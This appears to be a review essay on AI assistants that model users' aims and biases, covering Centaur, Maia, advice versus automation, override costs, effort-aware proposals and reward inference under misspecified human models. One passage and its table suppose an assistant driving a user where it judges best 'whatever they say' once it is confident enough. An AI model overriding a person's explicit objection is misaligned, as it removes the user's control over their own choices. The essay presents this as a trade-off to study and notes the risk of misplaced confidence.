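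When Centaur was published, its lead developer, Marcel Binz, said that other researchers needed to validate it. He also called it "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). Better versions would not answer the objection about explanation, but the original paper describes turning the model into a theory as the next step, which partly concedes that objection.

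Many of Centaur's successors use broader data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists three of them. Be.FM adds behavioural science literature, Socrates uses social surveys, and HumanLLM uses social media. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) includes scenarios and group statistics from dozens of management and psychology studies, and holds out some whole studies for evaluation. Group statistics can teach a model how common a mistake is, but are less useful for predicting who will make it.

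### Chess, where a program can score the mistakes

Chess programs play far better than any person, so they can measure how bad a human move is. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used this to study how to predict both people's moves and their mistakes. Their data came from Lichess, a free chess website. They made nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, for players rated from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first few moves of each game, the fastest types of game, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

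Stopping a strong chess program from looking far ahead did not make it good at imitating weak players. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading program, each with a different search limit. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including players much weaker than the program. The search budgets described earlier did help to predict human moves, but that model added search to a network that had already learned from human games.

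McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues built Maia, a chess model that learned from human games and does no search. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, and Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than existing programs. Each version was most accurate for players near the rating it had learned from, whereas Stockfish was always most accurate for the strongest players. This suggests that players at a given level share some mistakes, which a model can learn.

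*Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine versions of the original Maia with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. It predicted moves better than the original for almost all combinations of ratings and most levels of move quality.

Players with the same rating still have different weaknesses. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, trained Maia further on one player's games at a time, which significantly improved its predictions of that player's moves. A later system, Maia4All, needs as few as 20 games from a player. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes how it first matches the new player to players it has already modelled, then adjusts the match using the new player's own games.

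The same paper points out that the usual measure, the share of moves a model guesses correctly, doesn't capture how much a player's choices vary. Suppose a player finds the right move in a position 60% of the time and blunders the other 40%. A model that always guesses the right move gets the best possible accuracy here but never predicts the blunder, so an assistant needs the probability of each move.

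### From a predicted choice to an error

An assistant could combine a model like Maia with a program like Stockfish to decide when a warning is worthwhile. In this invented example, the probabilities come from the first and the costs from the second:

| Move | Chance that the player chooses it | Cost in the player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 50% | 0 points |
| Slightly worse move | 20% | 2 points |
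| Blunder | 30% | 30 points |

The expected loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 9.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the blunder. Without the last column, the assistant could identify which moves were likely but not which one to warn about.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to make a large mistake. It did significantly better than competing methods. This network does predict errors directly, but only because Stockfish had already labelled the mistakes in its training data.

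Most decisions have no equivalent of Stockfish to identify mistakes. A model might predict with 90% confidence that someone will order a takeaway tonight. The prediction is the same whether they are breaking a resolution to cook or celebrating a birthday, but they might want help only in the first case. More data would make the prediction more accurate, but the proof that choices underdetermine preferences implies that it would not settle whether the order is a mistake.

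Even in chess, knowing that a move is a blunder doesn't tell us why the player would make it. They may have overlooked the opponent's reply, or seen it and misjudged the resulting position. A prompt to check the opponent's options could help with the first problem, but the second calls for a lesson about that kind of position. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia therefore can't distinguish the two problems by itself.

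A predictive model can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this using an experiment where people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively or negatively. Given the records of the experiment, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

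Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur, using a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When they changed the formula to a weighted average of the two rules, it scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

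This time they fitted the formula to each participant separately, and this readable model was as good as the large one. An assistant could compare such a formula with the experts' actual reliability and tell someone that they give too much weight to the number of positive ratings. Centaur's predictions alone would not support that advice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes GeCCo, a system that automates much of this work. It uses a language model to write cognitive models as computer code, and these matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best handmade models.

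### Inferring a user's biases from conversation

A chatbot usually has a conversation with a person but few records of their choices, and there is little direct evidence that language models can infer an individual's biases from such data. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) gave several GPT models transcripts of real people's earlier dialogue and had them predict each person's decision. The models did better than chance, but not by enough to rely on their predictions for any one person. GPT-5's precision, the share of its predictions that were correct, reached 0.615 when it was instructed to behave in a biased way.

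Predicting the decision is also easier to check than identifying the bias behind it. *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets* tested bias identification more directly, although it used Chinese social media posts instead of conversations. GPT-4 had to identify *cognitive distortions*, unhelpful patterns of thinking such as expecting the worst. Its judgements were often plausible, but it tended to find too many distortions and sometimes chose the wrong ones. For example, the writer of one post concluded from a few failures that they would never pass their exams. GPT-4 labelled this as predicting the future and as a "should" statement, but missed the overgeneralisation that the reviewers considered central.

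Telling a model to expect bias can create a similar problem. When the GPT models in the dialogue study were told to play biased participants, they showed strong bias in every scenario, including an investment decision in which the real participants had shown no significant bias. An assistant that relied on such a simulation to model a user could warn them about a mistake they were not making.

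## How does an assistant use the estimate to choose its help?

An assistant with a posterior over a person's aims and biases can choose its help by predicting what the person would do after each kind. The value of a piece of help h is

value(h) = Σ P(R, θ | choices so far) × gain(h, R, θ) − cost(h)

Here R is a possible reward function, θ is a possible setting of the bias parameters, and the sum runs over every combination of R and θ. The gain is how much better off a person with those aims and biases would be, judged by their own aims, after reacting to the help. A suggestion worth 10 that the person would accept 5% of the time has an expected gain of 0.5. A suggestion worth 2 that they would accept 90% of the time has an expected gain of 1.8, so it is the better choice.

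The maze assistant described earlier weighed silence, reminders and recommendations in this way. Researchers have also built assistants that suggest actions, act on the person's behalf unless overruled, or propose changes that the person has to check. They tested all of these on simulated people, so the results apply to real people only if they react as the simulated ones did.

### Suggesting an action

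De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant for problems that a person has never faced before. For example, an architect designing a house for new clients has made no earlier choices about that house and may be unable to put the aims into words. The assistant knows how the task works and which kinds of aims and biases are possible, but not which ones this person has. At every step, the assistant suggests an action, the person does whatever they like, and the assistant uses what they did to update its posterior over their aims and biases. De Peuter and Kaski call this *AI-advised decision-making*.

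To predict how someone will respond to a suggestion, the assistant uses a user model with two stages. The person first picks the best action they can find on their own, following the Boltzmann choice rule with parameter β₁. They then compare this action, a, with the suggested one, a′, and switch with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

Q is the value of an action as the person sees it, so it includes the effects of their biases. De Peuter and Kaski give the second stage its own parameter, β₂, because comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them. In one of their tasks, β₂ is ten times β₁.

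Suppose someone is choosing between a gallery, worth 1.2 to them, and a park, worth 1.0, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 20. On their own, they pick the gallery 60% of the time. If the assistant suggests the gallery, this rises to 99%. If the assistant suggests the park by mistake, their chance of picking it rises only from 40% to 41%. A good suggestion therefore helps a lot and a bad one does little harm, as long as the person can recognise the better option when the assistant points it out.

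Biases can violate that condition. A manager who overestimates demand would accept a suggestion to produce too much. If the assistant's user model includes this bias, the assistant predicts that the manager would accept the bad suggestion and avoids making it.

### Planning by simulating possible people

The assistant chooses a suggestion by simulating many possible people. It draws one set of aims and biases from its posterior, simulates how that person would react to a series of suggestions, and scores the result by that person's aims. It repeats this with new draws, 750,000 times per suggestion in one task, concentrating on the suggestions that have worked best so far.

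Later suggestions in each simulation depend on earlier reactions, so the assistant can consider what it would learn from a reaction. In an invented example, an assistant helping to plan a day trip can make two more suggestions. A museum worth 5 and a gallery worth 4 are far from the route, while a café worth 2 and a church worth 1.5 are close to it. There is a 50% chance that the person refuses to consider anything far away. Otherwise, they accept every suggestion.

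The assistant does best by suggesting the museum first. If the person accepts, it suggests the gallery next, for a total of 9. If they refuse, it suggests the café, for a total of 2. This averages 5.5. An assistant that assumed nobody had this bias would take a refusal as a dislike of museums and still suggest the gallery, averaging 4.5. An assistant that assumed everyone had the bias would suggest only the café and the church, for a total of 3.5.

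### Results for day trips and stock

In De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip task, described earlier, a trip can last up to 12 hours. The person's aims are defined by which of 20 topics interest them and how much they mind paying for admission. De Peuter and Kaski ran the simulation 75 times, each time with new sights and a new person. About half of the simulated people ignored any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

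They compared advice with assistants that first learned the person's aims, by watching the person or asking them to compare trips, and then planned the trip without them. Advice led to significantly better trips than any of these assistants once the person had taken 18 actions. An advising assistant that could also change the trip directly did so from 8 interactions onwards. Direct changes helped because they could extend the route towards distant sights, which the biased people would then consider. In a further 50 runs where nobody had the bias, being able to change the trip directly gave no significant advantage.

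After two interactions, the assistant identified with 95% accuracy whether someone had the bias. Assistants that assumed everyone had it, or that nobody did, did significantly worse than this one after 11 interactions. Before that, the assumption made no difference because interesting sights near the route were good suggestions for everyone.

The other task used the simulated manager who may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. De Peuter and Kaski ran this 20 times for 50 steps each. The average rewards were:

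| Who decides what to make | Reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, after watching the manager for 10 steps | 165.6 |
| Manager, with advice that assumes pessimism | 173.3 |
| Manager, with advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Manager, with advice that assumes optimism | 179.9 |
| Manager, with advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Manager and assistant, with advice and direct decisions | 175.0 |
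| Assistant that knows the manager's true aims | 187.6 |

Advice that inferred the manager's bias did almost as well as an assistant that knew exactly what the manager wanted, and significantly better than advice that assumed a bias. But most of the benefit came from having advice at all. Advice that assumed pessimism still achieved 80% of the improvement over the manager working alone, and advice that assumed optimism achieved 91%.

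Letting the assistant make direct decisions improved the day trips but reduced the final reward in the production task. This may be because a person can remove an unwanted museum from a plan, but a manager can't undo last week's production. Direct decisions still saved the manager effort. When the manager had to take between 19 and 49 of the actions, combining advice with direct decisions did better than advice alone.

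De Peuter and Kaski think advice beat automation mainly because people ignored bad suggestions. They don't think better estimates explain the advantage, since the assistants' estimates of people's aims differed too little. But the simulated people ignored bad suggestions because they followed the two-stage model, which the assistant also used to predict them. The experiments didn't include people who respond to advice differently.

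### When people follow only some of the advice

The best plan for someone who follows all of it can be a poor recommendation for someone who follows only part. Suppose a person follows each piece of advice 60% of the time. A two-step plan is worth 10 if they follow both steps and nothing otherwise, while a one-step plan is worth 7 if they follow it and nothing otherwise. The two-step plan is better for someone who always follows advice, but for this person it is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 on average, compared with 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 for the one-step plan. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) develops a method for finding the best recommendations when people follow only some of the advice they get.

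Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments with real people by Elmalech and colleagues, in which suboptimal advice sometimes led to better results because the optimal advice was too difficult for people to accept.

An assistant can also give too much advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, combine the probability that a person follows advice with an option to say nothing, so that their assistant gives advice only at critical moments. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found in experiments that people responded more strongly to advice when they received it less often. Participants' own predictions also improved during the experiment, and an assistant that had learned when to advise then gave significantly less advice. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant makes a suggestion at every step, which does no harm in their simulations but might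 make real people less attentive.

### Acting unless the person overrules it

Çelikok and colleagues study an assistant that acts on the person's behalf, such as a self-driving car taking someone to lunch. The assistant chooses an action, and the person either lets it happen or replaces it with another one. Replacing it takes effort, which the model treats as a cost c. The person overrules the assistant if

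value of the person's preferred action − value of the assistant's action > c

Both values are as the person sees them, including any bias. The rule also assumes that the person expects the assistant to agree with them from the next step onwards. This simplification saves the person from having to predict everything the assistant might do later. The assistant doesn't know c or the strength of the bias, so it infers both from when the person overrules it.

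Consider again the person who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to doughnuts on the way. The car can take the short route past the doughnut shop or a detour that avoids it and takes two more steps. In this invented example, the restaurant is worth 24, the doughnuts are worth 12, and the person has the hyperbolic discount described earlier, with γ = 1. At the turn-off for the detour, the restaurant is 8 steps away by the short route and 10 by the detour. At the doughnut shop, it is 3 steps away. The person would see these losses from letting the car continue:

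Taking the detour: 24/9 − 24/11 = 0.48

Driving past the doughnut shop: 12 − 24/4 = 6

If c is below 0.48, the person rejects the detour and later stops for doughnuts. If c is between 0.48 and 6, they accept the detour but would take over if the car tried to drive past the shop. If c is above 6, the car can take the short route and drive past the shop. The detour is therefore useful only in the middle range. It works because a small delay seems unimportant while both meals are far away, but giving up doughnuts at the door of the shop seems like a large loss.

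In Çelikok and colleagues' simulations, when the cost was 0.2 or less, the strongly biased person overruled the car whenever they disagreed with it. From 0.21 to about 0.4, they accepted only the detour, and above that they also accepted the short route. In the narrow middle range, the assistant typically tried the short route first, then switched to the detour on later trips after the person had taken over at the doughnut shop.

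This assistant can help only people who are reluctant to take the wheel. A company could make the detour succeed more often by making the car harder to overrule, but this would also make it easier to take people where they don't want to go (a later section covers the use of biases against people).

An assistant can also change how the person weighs the choice. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) simulates an assistant that can change how much the person discounts future rewards. The main results cover only simulated people who could reach their goal with the best possible help. This excludes, for example, people who find acting so burdensome that no intervention would get them to start. The results therefore don't show how much such an assistant would achieve across everyone who tried it.

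### When the person knows better

The option to overrule also protects the person from the assistant's mistakes. Çelikok and colleagues tested this with the simulated forager described earlier, who thinks that diagonal moves always fail. When the assistant had the correct view, it worked out the forager's beliefs within about 10 steps. It then found situations where the forager would accept a diagonal move, and did better than the forager alone or an assistant that ignored how the forager would react.

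Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the beliefs, so that the assistant was wrong about diagonal moves and the person was right. Each time the person overruled the assistant, the person lost 0.05 and the assistant lost 0.2. An assistant that ignored the person did very badly, because the person kept overruling it. An assistant that inferred the person's beliefs learned to choose actions the person would allow, and soon did about as well as the person would have done alone.

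This assistant learned to go along with the person, but it didn't learn that it was wrong about diagonal moves. Even a version that knew the person's beliefs from the start kept that false belief, yet still matched the person's performance. The correction also depends on c being small. At c = 0.05, the person stops any action that seems to lose them more than 0.05. At c = 2, which is twice the reward for finding food, they would probably allow many of the assistant's mistakes.

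Modelling the person helped even when the person and the assistant both had correct beliefs. The assistant planned only approximately, so it sometimes chose badly on its own, and it did better when it accounted for what the person would overrule.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives more evidence that the user model matters for an assistant that acts. It trained each assistant to help one of eight simulated human models build a structure, then tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with models of rational or Boltzmann-rational people did worst. The best were trained with models that plan ahead while staying close to recorded human behaviour.

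### When the two disagree about the facts

An assistant and a person can have the same goal and evidence and still disagree about what to do, because they interpret the evidence differently. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*. Their example is a rover that has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. It can measure a rock from a distance or drive over to check it. The long-range sensor is reliable, as the assistant's model correctly assumes, but the person thinks it is nearly useless.

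In an invented example, a rock has a 50% chance of being good. The assistant correctly treats each reading as 95% accurate, so one positive reading raises its estimate that the rock is good to 95%. The person believes that readings are right only 55% of the time, so the same reading raises their estimate to 55%. They would need 15 positive readings in a row to reach 95%. If each reading takes as long as one step of driving and the rock is eight steps away, driving there is quicker than taking enough readings to convince them.

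Çelikok and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far apart the two sets of beliefs will be, on average, after another step. They measure the gap, D, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same:

average new gap ≤ (1 − m) × D + 3v√ε − (v × D / (√2 × ln(1/μ)))²

Here m measures how much random changes in the world reduce any earlier gap in beliefs, and v measures how much the observations reveal, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The person's error about the sensor is ε, and μ is a lower limit on the probability that either of them gives to any possible state. Rocks don't change between good and bad, so m is 0 and the first term leaves the gap unchanged. Only the last term can then reduce the gap, and that term is zero unless the rover takes time to make measurements.

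This is a theoretical analysis, and the simulations covered only tasks where both sides could see the full situation. The problem may be less severe with real people. Someone who saw 15 readings agree would probably start to trust the sensor, but the simulated person never revises their opinion of it. An assistant could also explain how reliable the sensor is. Çelikok and colleagues leave both possibilities to future work.

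### Proposals that take effort to check

Someone who would recognise a good suggestion may not have the time or energy to examine it. Zhu and colleagues' model of proposals accounts for this by subtracting the effort of evaluating a change from its benefit. In the earlier illustration, where a change at distance t has a benefit of t and takes an effort of 0.5t² to evaluate, the person accepts 50% of changes at distance 2 and 18% at distance 3. However, the response at distance 3 gives about three times as much information about their limit.

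A simple case shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the effort is 0.3t² or 0.7t². These are the probabilities it would give to the lower effort after each response:

| Proposal | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 2 | 69% | 31% |
| Distance 3 | 94% | 31% |

A refusal is equally informative at both distances, but an acceptance is much more informative at distance 3 because someone with the higher effort would almost never accept a change that large.

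Zhu and colleagues' planner uses this by looking two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it works out how its beliefs would change if the user accepted or refused, then finds the best second proposal in each case. They tested it on simulated users in a corridor that splits, after two steps, into four branches of four steps each. The user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one, and it can make five proposals.

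If effort is 0.3 times the squared distance, immediately proposing the end of the right branch has a benefit of 9.5 and takes an effort of 10.8. The user would accept this 21% of the time, and the assistant has only a one in four chance of guessing the branch. Proposing a point halfway along the right branch has a benefit of 5.5 and takes an effort of 4.8, and the user accepts it 67% of the time. The rest of the branch then has a benefit of 4 and takes an effort of 1.2, and the user accepts it 94% of the time. The assistant can therefore get much further by splitting the change in two.

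The results for 200 simulated users per assistant were:

| How the assistant chooses proposals | Users who reached their goal | Average final value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, ignoring effort | 0% | 1.29 |
| At random | 9.5% | 3.51 |
| One proposal ahead, assuming a typical user's effort | 20.0% | 1.90 |
| One proposal ahead, inferring this user's effort | 21.5% | 2.84 |
| Two proposals ahead, planning for what it will learn | 51.5% | 5.62 |
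| Two proposals ahead, not planning for what it will learn | 76.5% | 7.60 |
| Two proposals ahead, knowing the user's aims and limits | 99.0% | 9.41 |

When an assistant looked only one proposal ahead, inferring the individual user's effort made almost no difference to its success rate. With or without this inference, the assistant kept proposing the end of a branch, and users nearly always refused. Looking two proposals ahead helped much more, because the assistant could account for the value of stopping halfway.

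Of the two assistants that looked two proposals ahead, the simpler one did better. It updated its beliefs after real responses, but its planning ignored what future responses would teach it. Zhu and colleagues explain that planning for this information was partly redundant, since users' responses revealed their preferences anyway. Redundancy would explain why the other assistant did no better, but not why it did 25 percentage points worse. Planning for this information did give a clear advantage in the earlier simulation with two goals and only two proposals, which Zhu and colleagues designed to reward learning from the first response. The evidence for taking effort into account is therefore stronger than the evidence for planning around what a response will reveal.

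The advantage also disappeared when proposals were easier to check. When the effort of checking was 0.18 times the squared distance, users would accept the end of the right branch 95% of the time, so an assistant could try the branches in turn. The advantage shrank when the corridor was worth more, because users then got most of the value without reaching the end of a branch.

Data from real code reviewers fit the idea that larger changes are harder to accept. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers were less likely to merge larger AI-written changes, after controlling for which AI agent wrote them and how much the reviewers engaged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues that found the same pattern for every coding agent they studied. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree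 even on the direction of the effect, depending on which agents and projects they include. A larger change also has more room for bugs, so reviewers may reject it because of its quality rather than the effort of reading it.

Distance may also be the wrong measure of effort, since Zhu and colleagues suggest that for code, the dependencies between the changed parts may matter more. Renaming a variable in 50 files may be easier to check than rewriting one line that all 50 files rely on.

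An assistant can also offer several options at once, which gives the person more to check but makes a suitable one more likely. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off for a shopper who can also spend effort describing what they want. In the model, the effort of checking n products grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 10 products to 20 adds no more effort than going from one to two. If the assistant draws products from its posterior, the best approach can combine a partial description with a menu of several products. If it can also adjust how closely the menu follows the description, it does best to rely entirely on either describing or checking, whichever takes less effort, at least when products have many features. Logarithmic growth seems optimistic for a person who has to read every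 product page.

### How strongly to intervene

These forms of help differ in how much control they leave the person and how much harm they do when the estimate is wrong. A reminder leaves the whole decision to the person. If they hadn't forgotten, it wastes a moment of their attention. It can do more harm if the assistant is wrong about the fact it reminds them of, because the person may then act on a false memory.

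Advice also leaves the decision to the person, but it directs their attention to one option. If that option is bad, the harm is small when the person can judge it well, and larger when they share the assistant's mistake or have a bias that makes the option attractive.

With rerouting, the person has to act to keep control. Under Çelikok and colleagues' rule, the person lets through any action that seems to leave them worse off by no more than c, so c also limits the perceived harm from each mistaken action. Many small losses can still add up over a long trip. The limit also gives little protection if the person misjudges how much an action harms them.

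An assistant that automates a decision without allowing an override can get around a bias that would lead the person to refuse good advice, as it did in the day-trip task. But the person also can't stop it from pursuing the wrong aim. De Peuter and Kaski note that an assistant unsure of someone's aims therefore has to be more cautious when it automates than when it advises.

The right form of help depends on how confident the assistant is. Suppose the person is on the way to lunch again, and the assistant gives a probability p that they would regret stopping for doughnuts. Otherwise, doughnuts are what they want. With these invented gains and losses, the best choice is:

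| Form of help | Control the person keeps | Gain if they would regret it | Loss if they want doughnuts | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind them of their lunch plan | All | 1 | 0.1 | 9% to 17% |
| Suggest a street without a doughnut shop | All, but with their attention on one option | 3 | 0.5 | 17% to 43% |
| Take that street unless they object | They can overrule it, with some effort | 5 | 2 | 43% to 89% |
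| Drive to the restaurant whatever they say | None | 6 | 10 | Above 89% |

Below 9%, the assistant should say nothing. The ranges depend heavily on the losses. If ignoring the person's objections gave them a loss of 30 instead of 10, the assistant would need to be 97% sure before automating.

An assistant can reach that level of confidence too easily. In the earlier doughnut example, an assistant that considered two explanations was 97% sure after two trips that temptation was the explanation, while one that considered a third was 49% sure. Given the losses in the table, the first assistant would ignore the person's objections, and the second would take a detour that the person could refuse.

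## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

An assistant's user model can be wrong about the kind of bias a person has, its strength, or which options the person considered. The assistant might treat a short-sighted person as careless, assume they plan three steps ahead when they plan five, or conclude they rejected a shop they never noticed. More data can correct the estimate of a bias's strength if some setting of the model describes the person. If no setting does, the model is *misspecified*, and more data may only make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in their maze by giving the assistant the right model in advance.

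### The wrong kind of bias

In this invented example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby café, which is worth 1 to them, without considering a restaurant further away. The assistant tries to infer whether the restaurant is worth 1 or 4 to them, and starts by treating the two values as equally likely.

The visit reveals nothing about the restaurant, so the odds should stay even. But an assistant that applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 calculates that the person would choose the café 50% of the time if the restaurant were worth 1, and 5% of the time if it were worth 4. It therefore lowers the probability that the restaurant is worth 4 to 9% after one visit and below 1% after two. If the restaurant is worth 4, the assistant would have done better to ignore the visits.

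Chan, Critch and Dragan measured this effect in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with eight departures from perfect planning, such as optimism, hyperbolic discounting and short-sightedness. They used simulations because researchers can't choose a real person's biases or check the inferred aims against the true ones. Treating a biased person's errors as Boltzmann noise could give worse estimates of their aims than not learning from their behaviour. The wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the biases did.

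According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right plans if there is enough data and the person takes the best actions most often. The café visitor doesn't meet the second condition, so this result doesn't apply to them.

Some biases even made behaviour more informative, if the observer modelled them correctly. In one simulation, a driver has to merge between two cars. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver also merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot.

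Each driver had one of four reward functions. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, an observer with the right model typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing. This rose to 44% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 50% for those who planned three, even though planning fewer steps is not necessarily good for the driver, who may end up off the road. In the random decision problems that Chan and colleagues also simulated, every bias except a form of loss aversion improved the estimates at some strength, given enough data.

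### The right kind with the wrong strength

An error in the strength of the bias did less damage. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. The observer could even be slightly wrong about the kind of bias and still do better. For example, some simulated people looked a fixed number of steps ahead, and an observer who mistook them for people who discount the future steeply still made better estimates than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

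A designer should therefore probably work out which bias people have before trying to measure it precisely. But the comparison was with a Boltzmann model whose β was fixed at 10. An assistant that also estimated β might do less badly, because it could learn that the model fits poorly.

### How small errors can become large ones

A nearly correct model of a person can still lead to badly wrong conclusions about what they want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose aims are far from the inferred ones.

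In an example similar to theirs, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1. A number θ describes the person's taste, from 0 for low settings to 1 for high ones. An observer sees a setting of 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a window one trillionth wide around 0.9. The quirk affects only about 0.1% of their choices, yet it makes such a person by far the best explanation of this setting.

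Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to affect exactly the action the observer happened to record. But the proof shows that an observer can predict people accurately and still misunderstand what they want.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the aims ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the person's true choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply choices distinguish one set of aims from another. If c = 0.5, the limit on the error in the inferred aims is four times the model's error, and halving the model's error halves the limit.

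This requires two conditions. First, when the model is right, exactly one set of aims must fit the person's behaviour best. Second, if the person starts choosing an option less often as something becomes more valuable to them, they must not return to choosing it more often as that value keeps rising. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate even more. The model must also meet the second condition.

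Some people who give in to temptation don't. Take a sophisticated person with hyperbolic discounting (γ = 1) who is walking to a restaurant worth 20. It is five steps away by a route that passes a doughnut shop after three steps, or seven steps away by a detour. The value of the doughnuts determines their route:

| Value of the doughnuts | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.7 | Short | They can walk past the shop |
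| 6.7 to 10 | Detour | They know they would give in |
| Above 10 | Short | They want doughnuts from the start |

The short route loses its appeal and then regains it, so the guarantee doesn't cover this person.

### Tests of the encouraging result

Hong and colleagues first tested simulated people on small grids. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted in their planning. They then tested simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. These players misjudged the engines or were still learning. In both settings, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred aims.

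For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one network to imitate all ten players, then tried to infer the landing pad's position using models that blended near-perfect play with this network. The more of the network a blend contained, the more accurate the inferred position was.

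This supports the idea that better models of people lead to better estimates of their aims, but the test was fairly easy. The network was both the true player and part of the improved models, so each improvement was in exactly the right direction. A researcher who doesn't already have the answer could improve a model's predictions in some situations and make them worse in others.

### A more pessimistic result

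In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring errors by the squared difference between rewards. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change which plans are better, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal but lead to opposite plans. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two reward functions rank all plans in the same order.

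By this measure, the slightest mistake about how much a person discounts the future removes any guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, which is already a very large error. The same is true of a mistake about how the person thinks the world works. A wrong β, however, does not harm the ranking.

An invented example shows how a tiny mistake about discounting can matter. An observer assumes that a person multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.90. Under that assumption, a loss of 90 today followed by a gain of 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to the person, so the observer can't tell from their choices whether their reward function includes such a pair. If the true factor is 0.91, the pair is worth +1. A pair 100 times as large would be worth +100, and the pair could be any size. The observer could therefore choose a reward function that fits all the behaviour but is dominated by a pair of rewards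 that the person doesn't care about.

These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who rule out the unlimited pairs by assuming that only one set of aims fits best. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real problems, but they accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. An assistant that only has to find a landing pad is probably safe from these extreme cases, but they remain a risk for one that has to learn everything a person values from their behaviour.

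### The wrong list of options

An observer can also misjudge which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. An assistant that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

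In some cases, the observer infers the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose someone who wants to save money notices only a $14 sandwich and a $16 salad, and buys the sandwich. The assistant thinks they chose between the sandwich and two dishes costing $6 and $8. It considers two explanations, which start out equally likely: each dollar spent is worth −0.5 to the person, or +0.5. With β = 1, the results are:

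| Options the assistant assumes | Probability that the person likes spending |
|---|---|
| $14, $16 (correct) | 27% |
| $6, $8, $14 | 99% |
| $6, $8, $14, $16 | 95% |

Freedman and colleagues found such reversals in simulations on grids with patches of lava. In one example, the simulated person could choose between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The observer's list of options contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the observer inferred that the person liked both long walks and lava.

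This can happen when the person has missed the best option and the observer's list leaves out some of the options the person considered. In these cases, the observer's plans were worse than with the correct list by an average of 2.06, and by as much as 24.7. When the person had missed the best option but the observer's list included everything the person had considered, the average loss was only 0.23.

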